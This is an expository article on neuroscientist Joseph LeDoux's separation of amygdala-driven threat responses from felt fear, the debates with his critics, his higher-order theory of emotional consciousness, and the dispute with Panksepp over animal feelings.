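# Joseph LeDoux on consciousness, emotion and whether machines could have feelings

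## LeDoux's career and his separation of threat responses from felt fear

Joseph LeDoux is an American neuroscientist, now professor emeritus at New York University, who mapped how the amygdala, a group of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe, helps detect threats and trigger responses to them. He holds that this process does not produce the feeling of fear. In his view, a feeling requires a brain that can be aware of its own states, and he doubts that science can establish whether other animals have such brains. He told John Horgan in *Brain Explorer Rethinks Consciousness* (2026) that he and three colleagues had published a paper that year on the problems that hold back the science of consciousness, including its work on animals, fetuses and AI.

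Fear in this sense is a form of phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be afraid. When someone meets an aggressive dog, an onlooker can see them step back and measure their pounding heart, but cannot observe how the moment feels. The usual evidence for the feeling is what the person says. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) traces this reliance on verbal report to the nineteenth-century researcher David Ferrier, who warned that a rabbit's cry when someone pinches its foot may be a reflex without pain. Because human brains share the same basic functions, LeDoux thinks it fairly safe to assume that one person's report of fear refers to much the same thing as another's.

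### From split brains to rats

LeDoux came to brain research by accident while finishing a master's degree in marketing, when a course he took on learning and motivation turned out to be about memory in rats. He recalls in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From an Outsider to a Champion for the Cognitive Neuroscience of Emotion* (2026) that Stony Brook, on Long Island, was the only graduate programme that accepted him. There he worked with Michael Gazzaniga, an expert on split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the nerve connections between the two halves of the brain to control severe epilepsy. LeDoux's doctoral research dealt mostly with one of these patients, known as P.S.

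Usually only the left hemisphere can speak, while the right hemisphere controls the left hand. A split-brain patient therefore cannot talk about a picture that reaches only the right hemisphere, but he can point to a matching one with his left hand. In *Feelings*, LeDoux (2015) recounts an experiment in which he and Gazzaniga showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw while showing his right hemisphere a snow scene. The patient's left hand picked out a shovel, which goes with snow. His left hemisphere had information about the claw and the hand on the shovel, but not about the snow. When they asked him why he had chosen the shovel, he answered that he had seen a chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He came from the country, so this made sense to him. When a command to the right hemisphere made him wave, he said he thought he had seen a friend out of the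 window.

Gazzaniga concluded that consciousness works as an interpreter. Much of what people do starts in non-conscious processes, and they make sense of it afterwards by observing themselves and building a story. This led LeDoux to ask which behaviours start that way, and emotional behaviour looked like a good candidate. Extending the conclusion from P.S. to everyone else is an inference, because surgery had cut off his left hemisphere from information that an intact brain would share. LeDoux grants that some people would attribute the storytelling to a patient compensating for his deficits, but he and Gazzaniga decided that everyone does it.

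The two men moved to Cornell Medical School in 1978, and about a year later LeDoux began working with animals. He did not think he could study conscious emotion in rats, so he studied their behaviour. Reviewers of an early grant application told him that neuroscientists do not study emotion, so he presented the work as research on Pavlovian conditioning and kept his thoughts on emotional consciousness for the ends of book chapters. He later spent decades at New York University, and Psychiatric News' *Neuroscientists Propose New Model for Understanding Fear, Anxiety* identified him in 2016 as director of the university's Emotional Brain Institute, run with the Nathan Kline Institute. He no longer has a laboratory. In 2026 the Cognitive Neuroscience Society gave him its George A. Miller Award.

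### How a rat learns that a tone means danger

LeDoux made his name with a simple procedure. An experimenter plays a tone that initially means nothing to a rat and pairs it with a mild shock to the feet. Soon the tone alone makes the rat freeze, a defence that helps it escape a predator's notice. The tone also changes the rat's heart rate and blood pressure and raises its stress hormones. The rat often remembers the link between tone and shock for life.

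*Coming to terms with fear* (LeDoux, 2014) describes how a rat's brain learns to respond to a tone paired with a shock. Signals about the tone and the shock both reach the lateral nucleus of the amygdala. Before training, the tone excites the neurons there only weakly, while the shock excites them strongly. When the two coincide, the synapses that carry the tone signal grow stronger, and gene expression and protein synthesis then make the change last. The next time the tone sounds, activity spreads from the lateral nucleus through the amygdala to the central nucleus, whose outputs produce the freezing, the bodily changes and a general rise in brain arousal. This explanation of the freezing holds whether or not the rat feels afraid.

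Human patients show that this learning does not depend on conscious memory. People with hippocampal damage can acquire the conditioned response without remembering the training, while people with amygdala damage remember the training but do not acquire the response.

### Why "fear circuit" became "defensive survival circuit"

LeDoux himself had called this pathway the fear system, a name that became popular and misled people. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022), he describes the "amygdala fear centre" turning up in novels, songs, T-shirts and essential oils, and lecture hosts crediting him with discovering how feelings of fear arise from the amygdala. He had tried to distinguish threat responses from felt fear, but admits he was not always as clear as he should have been.

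The trouble went back to behaviourism, the school that confined psychology to observable stimuli and responses. Researchers from that tradition went on using the word "fear", mostly as shorthand for whatever links a threat to a defensive response. LeDoux wrote to several of them to ask what they had meant, and the four who answered all said they had not meant a conscious feeling. One was Michael Fanselow, later among LeDoux's sharpest critics, who thought scientific definitions ought to replace the layman's. But O. Hobart Mowrer, a founder of the field, had meant a conscious feeling, so readers had little chance of telling which meaning a researcher intended.

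In his 2012 article "Rethinking the Emotional Brain", LeDoux proposed reserving "fear" for the conscious experience. He renamed the circuit a defensive survival circuit, which detects danger and controls bodily and behavioural responses without itself producing a feeling. Other survival circuits handle feeding, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction. Bacteria have to manage these things too, which is one of his reasons for not calling the circuits emotional. Two years later he asked colleagues to say "threat conditioning" instead of "fear conditioning". He had expected them to ignore what he said about consciousness, but he thought the new label would be harmless because they already used "defence" and "fear" interchangeably. They resisted the label as well, though he told Horgan that it has since become more common.

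He also insists that only the terminology was new. By the mid-1980s he was arguing that separate brain mechanisms control emotional responses and generate conscious feelings. In his 1996 book *The Emotional Brain*, he wrote that the amygdala controls unconscious emotional behaviour and that conscious fear comes from interpretation in Gazzaniga's sense. LeDoux used to apply the word "emotion" to the non-conscious state and reserve "feeling" for the experience, but he now says that the emotion is the conscious feeling. "Unconscious fear" is therefore a standard phrase in his early work but close to a contradiction in his later work.

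### The evidence that responses and feelings come apart

LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine made the case to clinicians in *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety* (2016), which proposes a "two-system" framework in which one set of circuits produces defensive responses and another produces feelings. Fanselow and his UCLA colleague Zachary Pennington criticised the framework in a letter and then in a longer article. They argue that a single "central fear generator", with the amygdala as a major component, drives the bodily, behavioural and felt parts of fear together.

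Felt fear and bodily responses often do not rise and fall together, as they should if one source produced both. Taschereau-Dumouchel, Michel and colleagues (2022), in *Putting the "mental" back in "mental disorders"*, which LeDoux co-wrote, cite patients who report intense fear while their heart rate or skin conductance stays normal or even low, and others who show the opposite pattern. Beta-blockers can steady a racing heart and trembling hands without necessarily reducing the anxiety. Fanselow and Pennington (2018), in *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework*, counter that heart rate and skin responses do track reported fear as people learn a threat, unlearn it and relapse, and that measurement error would weaken any correlation. A weak correlation cannot settle the matter alone, since a single source with several noisy outputs would produce one too.

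Threats that people do not consciously perceive are better evidence. When experimenters present a threat subliminally, the body reacts and amygdala activity rises, yet participants report neither the stimulus nor any particular feeling, even when told to look inward for one. Results are similar in people with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex but can respond to things they say they cannot see. Visual threats trigger bodily responses and amygdala activity in these patients without any obvious fear.

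Fanselow and Pennington answer that a feeling may need a stronger signal from the generator than a change in heart rate does. LeDoux accepts that conditioning with subliminal threats is sometimes weaker, which he attributes to the degraded input needed to prevent awareness, so their explanation remains possible. They add that two truly separate systems should also allow felt fear with no bodily or behavioural response, and that they know of no such case. The patients with high reported fear and a low heart rate come close, but a low reading on one or two measures does not show that there was no response at all.

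The evidence from amygdala damage is more dramatic and harder to interpret. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition, can destroy the amygdala on both sides of the brain. In a 2013 experiment, Justin Feinstein and colleagues had three women with such damage take one deep breath of gas containing 35% carbon dioxide, a standard way to bring on panic lasting 30 seconds to a minute. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) reports that all three women panicked, gasping and trying to tear off their masks as their heart rates shot up. Only three of the 12 healthy volunteers panicked. Before the test, the patients had been quite calm, while many of the volunteers were already sweating and their hearts were speeding up.

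The three patients' cases show that a person can feel terror without a working amygdala. Three patients are too few to say much about rates, so the team's suggestion that a healthy amygdala holds panic in check remains tentative. Scientific American's *Humans Can Feel Terror Even If They Lack Brain's "Fear Center"* reports that one of the patients, S.M., had not felt fear since childhood. LeDoux commented in the same article that there was plenty of evidence that the amygdala is involved in responses to threats, but "very little evidence that it generates the conscious experience of fear".

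Two years earlier, though, S.M. had seemed to be evidence that felt fear depends on the amygdala. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) reports that in an exotic pet shop she held a snake for more than three minutes, asked 15 times to touch one of the larger snakes and never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. In a haunted house she led the group, startled one of the monsters by poking it in the head and rated her fear at 0 throughout. She found ten frightening film clips entertaining. For three months she also carried an electronic diary that asked her to rate 50 emotion words at random moments. Only six words got the lowest possible score in all 156 entries, and they included "afraid", "scared" and "fearful". The team concluded that without the amygdala, an outside threat doesn't trigger the state of fear, so there is no fear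 to feel. They also predicted that threats from inside the body would work through other structures, probably in the brainstem, and the carbon dioxide result fits that prediction.

Pine and LeDoux, replying to their critics, wrote that the same group had later reported "opposite" findings. That word is too strong, because snakes and suffocation are different threats. Fanselow and Pennington make the stronger point that the patients had both the feeling and the bodily response with the carbon dioxide, while S.M. had neither the fear nor the avoidance in the pet shop. If the amygdala drove only one of the two, these patients should have had one without the other, but the feeling and the response were always present or absent together. The panic also doesn't surprise the critics, who think the most immediate dangers depend more on another region, the periaqueductal gray. The patients do refute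 the popular idea that fear resides in the amygdala alone, but Fanselow and Pennington never held it. The main evidence for separating threat responses from felt fear comes from subliminal threats and blindsight.

### What psychiatry would lose, and what the words should mean

The critics' larger worry is practical. Fanselow and Pennington (2017), in *The Danger of LeDoux and Pine's Two-System Framework for Fear*, take the framework to mean that behaviour and physiology cannot predict feelings. In that case, neither animal research nor bodily measurements in people would tell clinicians anything about felt fear, and psychiatry would have to rely on what patients say. In their later article, they warn that a dedicated soldier may play fear down and someone who wants a prescription may play it up. The research also could not include young children or adults who cannot use language.

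Pine and LeDoux deny the premise in a reply printed with Fanselow and Pennington's letter. They say the circuits are distinct but interact, so a treatment that changes behaviour and physiology can change feelings indirectly. In their view, animal research remains valuable if researchers interpret it as evidence about responses they can measure in both animals and people. They concede that self-report is a poor guide to people's motives and an imperfect one to their past experiences, but they consider it a good guide to what someone is feeling now, and at least as reliable as the physiological measures. Their reply removes the most alarming consequences, but it also makes the two systems less separate than the name suggests. Much then depends on how far the defensive circuit shapes the feeling.

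Fanselow and Pennington argue that, in LeDoux's own diagrams, input from the defensive circuit is what distinguishes fear from any other thought, so a single generator would still produce both the feeling and the defensive responses. LeDoux's 2014 paper suggests a possible answer. People also fear failing an exam or leading a meaningless life, and he holds that some fears involve no survival circuit. He compares fear to a soup, whose ingredients exist independently of it and none of which is essential. His higher-order account of feeling is meant to explain how such ingredients become felt fear. His critics would not call a bare judgement of danger "fear", because they reserve the word for the coordinated response.

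The philosopher Andrea Scarantino accepts far more of LeDoux's science but would not reserve the word "fear" for conscious feelings. In *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?* (2018), he agrees that different circuits implement defensive behaviour and feelings, and is sympathetic to the higher-order approach. But he would call the motivational state "basic fear", whether or not anyone feels it, and speak of "the feeling of fear" when someone does. That would let scientists attribute basic fear to infants and animals without first settling what they experience.

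Scarantino argues that common sense does not clearly favour LeDoux, because people who say that Tom shot the bear because he was afraid are treating fear as a cause of action. He adds that common sense should not decide the matter anyway, just as astronomers did not reinstate Pluto as a planet just because the public was confused. Many emotion researchers already distinguish emotions from feelings, so they may read LeDoux's claim that fear involves the cortex as a claim about the system that motivates defence rather than the feeling.

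LeDoux's earlier writing answers some of this. He holds that publicly funded scientists owe the public plain terms, and that people will take an everyday word in its everyday sense, however a specialist defines it. He can also point to his own experience with "implicit fear", a term close to "basic fear" that he used for years and that people kept hearing as a feeling. This is a good argument about communication, but it doesn't resolve Scarantino's underlying disagreement with him. Scarantino thinks a theory of emotion should mainly explain how emotions motivate behaviour, while LeDoux wants it to explain how feelings come about.

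### Drugs and the feelings of patients

LeDoux thinks the old vocabulary has done damage in medicine. Drug developers commonly test candidates on the behaviour of animals before trying them on patients. If one fear circuit produced the freezing, the racing heart and the feeling, a drug that calmed a rat should also relieve a frightened person. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues argue that the single-circuit assumption was wrong and that the effort was therefore bound to fail. Decades of research have failed to yield effective new drugs of this kind, and pharmaceutical companies have cut back their psychiatric programmes. LeDoux told Horgan that such drugs can help with behavioural and physiological symptoms but "will never effectively relieve the subjective feelings" that lead people to see a doctor.

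"Never" goes further than LeDoux's earlier position. In 2015 he wrote that reducing arousal in the brain and body would itself alter the conscious experience of fear or anxiety, and he and Pine made much the same point in their reply. The poor record of drug development also has other possible explanations. Fanselow and Pennington note that animal tests did predict the effects of benzodiazepines, a long-established class of anti-anxiety drugs. They also discuss D-cycloserine, which researchers hoped would boost exposure therapy, the treatment in which patients face what they fear until the fear subsides. Clinical trials gave mixed results, but so had studies in rats, where the drug sped up the unlearning of fear but did not stop the fear from coming back. They argue that developers chose a weak drug and read the animal research carelessly.

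Some clinical researchers nevertheless agree with LeDoux. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, a review of how laboratory findings carry over to therapy, accepts that the defensive circuitry contributes to conscious fear but does not determine it. LeDoux still sees a place for treatments aimed at that circuitry, such as exposure and related methods, which change how the brain responds to a threat. He also sees a place for therapies based on insight or on changing beliefs, which work partly through conscious thought.

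## How LeDoux thinks the brain produces a conscious emotion

LeDoux's explanation of felt fear grew out of a debate about vision. In *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness* (2017), he and the philosopher Richard Brown argue that the brain produces the experience of being afraid in the same way as the experience of seeing a strawberry, and that only the inputs differ. They attribute both experiences to what they call the general network of cognition, a set of circuits in the prefrontal, parietal and insular cortex that also support attention and working memory, which briefly holds information while a person uses it.

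### What it takes to see a strawberry

Suppose a woman looks at a ripe strawberry, and her visual cortex forms a representation of something small and red. On a first-order theory, this is enough for her to experience the strawberry consciously. The philosopher Ned Block defends a theory of this kind, and thinks the prefrontal cortex only lets her think about the experience or report it. On a higher-order theory, she experiences the strawberry consciously only if her brain also represents the visual state itself. David Rosenthal, the leading higher-order theorist, thinks this further representation has a content such as "I am seeing red".

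LeDoux and Brown side with Rosenthal, largely because Block's view allows for experiences that people do not know they are having. LeDoux and Brown find such experiences hard to imagine, and hard for science to confirm or rule out. Block accepts them because perception seems richer than thought. Block (2024) points out in *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* that in many mental tasks people can handle only about four letters or similar items at once, while perception seems to represent many more. For example, listeners can tell thousands of sounds apart, but even people with perfect pitch recognise only about 100 pitches.

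Defenders of cognitive theories reply with experiments in which people watch videos whose colours and shapes are normal only where they are looking. Viewers often fail to notice anything odd at the edges, which suggests that experience is less detailed than it seems. But they may have seen the odd edges without forming a thought about them, and the two sides disagree about whether this is possible.

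### An experiment that matched performance

Brain scans seem to support the higher-order side. The visual cortex responds to a picture whether or not people report seeing it, while prefrontal areas become more active when they do. But people usually also do better at a task when they are aware of what they are looking at. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco, in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds*, warn that comparing aware and unaware trials may therefore identify the brain activity behind good perception instead of awareness.

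Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham found a way to hold performance steady. In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (2006), they briefly showed people a square or a diamond, followed by a mask, a larger figure that fits closely around the shape's outline and makes it harder to see. Participants said which shape had appeared, then whether they had seen it or guessed. As the delay before this kind of mask lengthens, accuracy falls and then rises again, so two different delays can give the same accuracy. Participants identified the shapes about equally well at delays of 33 and 100 milliseconds, but they more often said they had guessed at 33.

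The scans showed a difference between the delays in only one area, the middle of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which was more active at the longer delay (Bownds, 2006, *Brain correlates of visual consciousness*). Parietal activity was higher when participants answered correctly, but did not differ between the delays.

Jannati and Di Lollo obtained the same pattern of answers from 30 students in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking* (2012), using delays of 35 and 105 milliseconds, but they explain it differently. At the short delay, the target and mask fuse into one image containing four small black triangles, and a viewer can work out the shape from the triangles. At the long delay, the viewer sees the shape itself. They then asked 22 other people to find a missing dot, a task that offered the same cue at every delay, and reported awareness matched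 whenever accuracy did. Balsdon and Azzopardi also repeated the original experiment in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, and the difference disappeared when they measured accuracy with a test that removes people's bias towards one answer.

Morales and colleagues still defend the general method. They argue that when people perform equally well but report different awareness, the difference need not be due to how willing they are to say "seen". But the 2006 result is weak support on its own, because the difference in prefrontal activity may reflect whether people inferred the shape or saw it.

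Lau's later work with Megan Peters raises a related doubt about the subliminal threats that LeDoux relies on. As *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* recounts, they looked for healthy people who could tell which way a faint pattern tilted without being aware of the pattern, and found no evidence of this. People who deny seeing a subliminal threat may therefore have glimpsed something. That would not show that they felt fear, and it does not affect the evidence from blindsight patients.

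### Experience without a matching sensory state

In Rosenthal's version, a sensory state becomes conscious because a higher-order state represents it. A rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people with severe damage to the visual cortex have rich and vivid visual hallucinations, is a problem for this idea. LeDoux and Brown reason that these patients have few or no sensory representations for a higher-order state to be about. They therefore adopt Brown's earlier theory, HOROR ("higher-order representation of a representation").

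In this theory, the brain first forms a nonconscious higher-order representation, which can draw on the senses, memory or both. A second, thought-like representation then represents the first, and the conscious experience consists of having this second representation. A hallucinating patient can have both representations without a matching state in the visual cortex. Ordinary experience requires only passive noticing, but someone who deliberately studies how a strawberry's red looks to her needs another layer of representation.

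The argument from Charles Bonnet syndrome depends on how much visual tissue the damage destroyed. LeDoux and Brown write that the patients "presumably" lack the sensory representations, but a first-order theorist can suppose that surviving visual tissue produces the hallucinations.

Block also objects more generally to theories that allow experience without a sensory state. Someone can think that she is seeing a surface as pure red and pure green all over at the same time, but the thought does not give her that experience. Producing the experience takes a device that tracks the eye and holds the image still on the retina. LeDoux and Brown require an "appropriate" higher-order representation, so they have to explain why this thought does not qualify. *The hatching of consciousness*, a review that compares LeDoux's views with those of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, objects that LeDoux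 does not engage with longstanding criticisms of higher-order theory.

### Adding the self

The other change in 2017 concerns the "I" in "I am seeing red". In earlier higher-order theories, this "I" marks the state as the person's own without making her aware of herself. LeDoux and Brown think an emotion also requires self-awareness, and they take this distinction from the memory researcher Endel Tulving.

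Tulving distinguished three kinds of consciousness. Anoetic consciousness is experience without explicit knowledge, such as the sense that a room is familiar. Noetic consciousness is awareness of facts, and goes with semantic memory, the store of general knowledge. Autonoetic consciousness is awareness of oneself as the one having the experience, and goes with episodic memory, which lets people relive their past and imagine their future. Knowing what happened, where and when is autonoetic only if the person is also aware that it happened to her.

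LeDoux and Brown treat the self as a schema, stored knowledge that shapes how someone interprets a situation. The self-schema contains a person's autobiographical memories of who she is, what has happened to her and how she tends to think, act and feel. When the brain re-represents a nonconscious representation that includes the self-schema, the person has an autonoetic experience.

### How a snake becomes frightening

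In their example, someone finds a snake at her feet. Her visual cortex forms a representation of the snake. Connections with the medial temporal lobe, which stores and retrieves explicit memories, add what she knows about snakes, including that they can hurt people. The general network of cognition combines the visual representation with these facts in working memory, still nonconsciously. When the network re-represents the combination, she becomes noetically aware that a dangerous situation is unfolding, but she is not yet afraid.

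Once the self-schema joins the representation, she is aware that she herself is involved. This awareness is not enough for an emotion, because she could be just as aware of herself looking at a pencil. She also needs a fear schema, which holds knowledge about harmful things, how bodies react to them and how she has coped with danger before. She notices that she has frozen and that her heart is racing. These signs match part of the schema and activate the rest of it. She now experiences the situation as one in which she is afraid.

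The defensive survival circuit works in parallel with the general cortical network and can start before it. The circuit's effects on the body and on brain arousal feed back into the network, and the amygdala's direct connections to the cortex draw attention to the snake. These effects change the information available to the network and so shape the fear.

This sequence gives LeDoux an answer to Fanselow and Pennington, who argued that only input from the defensive circuit distinguishes fear from other thoughts in his diagrams. In the 2017 account, the fear schema can also distinguish them. But LeDoux and Brown say that children learn these schemas and that past emotions build them up, so it is unclear what a child's first fear consists of.

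### What follows about emotions

According to LeDoux and Brown, one consequence is "no self, no emotion", meaning that an event produces no emotion in someone it does not affect. A friend's suffering moves her because the friend is part of her self, and a stranger's moves her because she puts herself in the stranger's place.

They also conclude that there are no unconscious emotions and that people can never be mistaken about which emotion they are feeling. If someone felt afraid, she was afraid, even if an observer is right that anger would have fitted her behaviour better. Both conclusions follow from defining an emotion as a conscious experience, so no experiment could overturn them. Someone like Scarantino, who defines emotions by how they motivate behaviour, will not accept them.

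Their claim about the amygdala is easier to test. They predict that damage to a survival circuit should weaken fear without eliminating it. The patients who panicked after breathing carbon dioxide fit this prediction, but S.M.'s fearlessness in the haunted house fits it less well. LeDoux and Brown say nobody knows whether fear without the amygdala's contribution feels different.

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp drew the opposite conclusion from brain stimulation. He believed that subcortical circuits generate basic feelings directly, and people can report something like fear when an electrode stimulates the amygdala. LeDoux and Brown answer that these reports are vague, and that the stimulation may cause unpleasant arousal that people then interpret as fear. With this interpretation, they do not need two separate sources of consciousness, one in the cortex and one below it, but the reports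 alone do not rule out Panksepp's view.

### Memory and the prefrontal cortex

LeDoux came to think that memory matters even for simple perception. Cherries and red marbles look alike, and people have to learn that only cherries are food. In *How does the non-conscious become conscious?* (2020), he points out that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex receives more input from memory circuits and other prefrontal areas than from the visual cortex. The nonconscious state just before an experience may therefore already be in the prefrontal cortex and combine sensation with memory. This makes the prefrontal cortex a plausible location for HOROR's nonconscious representation.

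With Lau, LeDoux extended the idea to all conscious experience. *Seeing consciousness through the lens of memory* (LeDoux and Lau, 2020) uses a three-part model of memory to explain experiences from the colour of an apple to full-blown fear. In their later version, the way red looks depends on how it compares with other experiences, such as being more like pink or orange than like blue. The brain holds these comparisons as implicit memory, which a person uses without recalling anything. More complex experiences such as fear also require facts and personal memories. The 2017 paper had used memory mainly to explain how people understand a situation, but the work with Lau also uses it to explain what a bare sensation is like.

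Researchers still dispute how much of an experience the prefrontal cortex represents. Block describes an experiment, designed jointly by advocates of rival theories, in which researchers could tell from prefrontal activity whether people were looking at faces or letters, but not which way a face was turned. Three laboratories found that prefrontal and parietal activity lasted only a few hundred milliseconds, although people looked attentively at a picture for up to a second and a half and said they saw it throughout. Block suspects that much of this activity reflects people's thoughts about what they have seen.

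Lau's view avoids part of the problem. He suggests that the prefrontal cortex may only monitor sensory information and point to where the sensory cortex holds it, without copying it. A classifying mechanism can then mark a signal as real, self-generated or noise, which would explain why imagining a friend's face differs from seeing it. Because a pointer contains no picture of the face, being unable to read the picture from prefrontal activity would not count against this view.

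LeDoux's language of re-representation is more open to objection. He accepts that prefrontal models lack some of the detail in the visual cortex, but people seem to experience that detail, so he has to explain how it enters experience. He also allows that someone without any prefrontal cortex might still have some conscious experience, especially of simple things, through areas further back in the brain. This concession is sensible because brain circuits overlap so much, but it makes the theory harder to refute with evidence from brain damage.

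### Four realms in place of a self

LeDoux told Horgan that, while writing *The Four Realms of Existence* (2023), he came to see the self as "an unnecessary construct". He thinks the centuries-old ideas of self and personality obscure as much as they reveal. He instead describes a human being as a composite of four realms that work together at every moment. Lundh (2026) sets out these realms in a review that shares the book's title, *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*.

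The biological realm consists of metabolism and replication, and all living things belong to it. The neurobiological realm arrived with nervous systems about 800 million years ago and brought faster responses, reflexes and habits. In the cognitive realm, an animal builds mental models from internal representations, so it can simulate an action before taking it. The conscious realm adds experience. Each realm depends on the ones before it, and LeDoux regards all four as fundamentally biological.

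Dropping the self is compatible with "no self, no emotion". In 2017 LeDoux already treated the self as a collection of memories, and those memories keep their role in the book, where he still describes fear as an autonoetic experience that comes from interpreting oneself as being in danger. He no longer uses the self to explain a person's behaviour, but he still thinks fear requires the brain to represent the person in danger. The slogan would be more accurate, though less catchy, as "no self-representation, no emotion".

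The book also splits working memory into two mental models. The preconscious model combines perceptions and memories into a running story, in a neural code that is neither verbal nor visual. It uses this story to start speech and goal-directed action. In an easy conversation, for example, people rarely choose each word consciously, though they may have to think when the topic changes. The preconscious model also feeds the conscious model, whose content is what the person experiences. The conscious model feeds back into the preconscious one, which keeps experience coherent from moment to moment.

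LeDoux calls the proposal a work in progress. It extends what he and Gazzaniga concluded from the split-brain patient P.S. by explaining why people's actions, words and experiences do not always agree. It also weakens the evidence he values most, which is what people say they feel. If speech comes from the preconscious model and not from the experience itself, a person could feel one thing and report another. Lundh gives the example of someone who says "I am not angry" in an angry voice, and guesses that most listeners would believe the tone over the words. LeDoux can still hold that nobody is mistaken about what they feel, but he cannot infer that what they say is correct.

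### What makes a model conscious, and where feelings come in

Lundh asks why only one of the two models is conscious. Mental models belong to the cognitive realm, so re-representing their contents could just be more cognition, and a separate conscious realm would then be unnecessary. LeDoux agrees that working memory and mental models are not enough for experience, and he adds the story that runs through them. But he describes the story's code as nonconscious too. The 2017 paper had identified experience with having the right re-representation, which is a clearer answer but does not explain why this representation feels like anything when others do not.

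Anoetic consciousness may fill some of the gap. In 2017 LeDoux and Brown built their account on noetic and autonoetic consciousness, but in the book LeDoux writes that anoetic consciousness makes the other two "feel like something in us". His examples include the feeling that one's body is one's own and the sense that a remembered name is wrong. He calls this tacit experience the default condition of consciousness and thinks it takes the least energy.

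This makes it harder to say where an emotion begins. The book also holds that people need the word for a particular emotion in order to feel it. This goes beyond the 2017 paper, which held that language shapes emotions but might not be essential to them. Lundh asks whether people really cannot feel angry, joyful, hungry or in pain without labelling the feeling. LeDoux answers, for fear, that someone can feel aroused, uncomfortable or distressed without a label, and that this vague feeling may later turn into fear. In that case, the person already feels something bad before interpreting it as fear. LeDoux also raises the possibility of a primitive, "perhaps first-order" kind of sentience, which would bring him closer to Block than his theory of emotion suggests.

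## Whether other animals have emotions

LeDoux and Jaak Panksepp agreed that humans share ancient survival circuits with other mammals, but Panksepp thought these circuits also generate feelings. In his view, a rat that flees feels something like fear, even if it cannot reflect on the feeling. *Reconciling cognitive and affective neuroscience perspectives* (Panksepp, Lane and colleagues, 2017) is a written debate on this question. Panksepp and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms argued that feelings arise in subcortical circuits, while Richard Lane and Ryan Smith defended a cognitive account closer to LeDoux's.

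### Feelings without a cortex

Panksepp's main evidence came from electrical stimulation of the brain. Stimulating certain subcortical sites can make a mammal explore, attack, flee, play or show separation distress, depending on the site. Panksepp inferred seven emotional systems and wrote their names in capitals, such as SEEKING and FEAR, to distinguish them from the everyday words. The animals also treat the stimulation as good or bad. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* reports that they work hard to turn on stimulation of the pleasant systems. They escape stimulation of RAGE, FEAR and PANIC (the separation system), and avoid it when they can.

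Panksepp and Solms treat this seeking and avoiding as a measure of feeling. They assume that rewards work because they feel good, and they point out that people report matching emotions when a current stimulates the corresponding parts of their brains. Emotional behaviour takes the least current to produce in the periaqueductal gray, and more as the electrode moves forward. Stimulating the neocortex, the large outer part of the cortex, never produces it, and animals neither seek nor avoid such stimulation.

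Much of this behaviour also survives without a neocortex. Rats that lose theirs soon after birth learn poorly, but they still play-fight and show all the basic kinds of emotional behaviour. *Affect before diagnosis* (2026) recounts how Panksepp asked 16 graduate students to watch pairs of rats for half an hour. One rat in each pair had lost its cortex at three days old, and the other had had sham surgery. Twelve students mistook the intact rat for the one without a cortex, mostly because the rat without one seemed more engaged. The exercise also shows how poorly people judge what lies behind lively behaviour, which is LeDoux's complaint about research on animal feelings.

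### How LeDoux explains the same evidence

LeDoux accepts that these circuits exist but thinks they work nonconsciously. He thinks the current causes vague arousal, which people interpret as fear. LeDoux and Brown point out that Panksepp himself described the raw states as lacking reflective awareness and "perhaps truly unconscious", and they see no convincing evidence that anyone feels such states.

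A rat that presses a lever for electrical brain stimulation probably isn't interpreting its arousal, but LeDoux can still explain its behaviour by saying that rewards and punishments shape behaviour whether or not the animal feels them. In *What the functions of consciousness are*, LeDoux (2025) recalls that the psychologist Edward Thorndike first attributed such learning to feelings of pleasure and pain but later took this back. Panksepp and Solms think feelings do explain the behaviour. They predicted that animals would avoid stimulation of brain sites where stimulation frightens people, and they count the avoidance as confirmation. But a nonconscious punishment signal would produce the same avoidance, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

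Panksepp and Solms also dispute LeDoux's best evidence, the experiments in which people respond to subliminal threats without reporting fear. They suggest that researchers may not have measured feelings sensitively enough, and they cite work in which emotional words changed how people felt even though they couldn't detect the words. If they are right, a person can feel something without being aware of what caused it. This seriously challenges the claim that people in these experiments feel nothing, but it doesn't show that the feeling arises below the cortex.

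Panksepp and Solms also report preliminary results that support LeDoux's view more than the two acknowledge. Low doses of drugs that act on the SEEKING and PANIC systems led healthy people to give "almost comically variable" reports of their experience. Panksepp and Solms take this as evidence of how much the cortex elaborates on a raw feeling, but LeDoux would expect the same result if each person interpreted a vague arousal differently. The two also acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested whether animals can distinguish stimulation at one pleasant brain site from another, or at one unpleasant site from another. If an animal could tell FEAR from PANIC, general arousal would not explain the difference well, although the animal might still feel nothing.

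The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks basic feelings arise when the brain represents the body's state, and he came to locate them in subcortical circuits instead of the cortex. LeDoux and Brown reply that patients with impaired bodily feedback differ from other people mainly in how strongly they feel. This suggests that signals from the body adjust feelings but don't create them.

### Behaviour older than feeling

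In *The Deep History of Ourselves* (2019), LeDoux traced survival behaviour back to the beginning of life. Bacteria move towards useful substances and away from harmful ones. Protozoa behave in similar ways and can learn a little, using some of the same genes as animals, though they have no neurons. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, he explains that each species meets the same basic needs with the body it has. He thinks rats inherited these needs from microbes, but not the movements that meet them. Bacteria meet these needs without hunger or fear, so he concludes that protective behaviour is not evidence of feeling.

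This is a good reply to anyone who infers fear from flight alone. It is less effective against Panksepp, because a rat that learns to switch on a current is doing more than moving away from harm. But Panksepp and Solms mention that even invertebrates come to prefer places where they have received drugs that are addictive to mammals. So either feeling is very widespread among animals, or this kind of test is too easy to pass.

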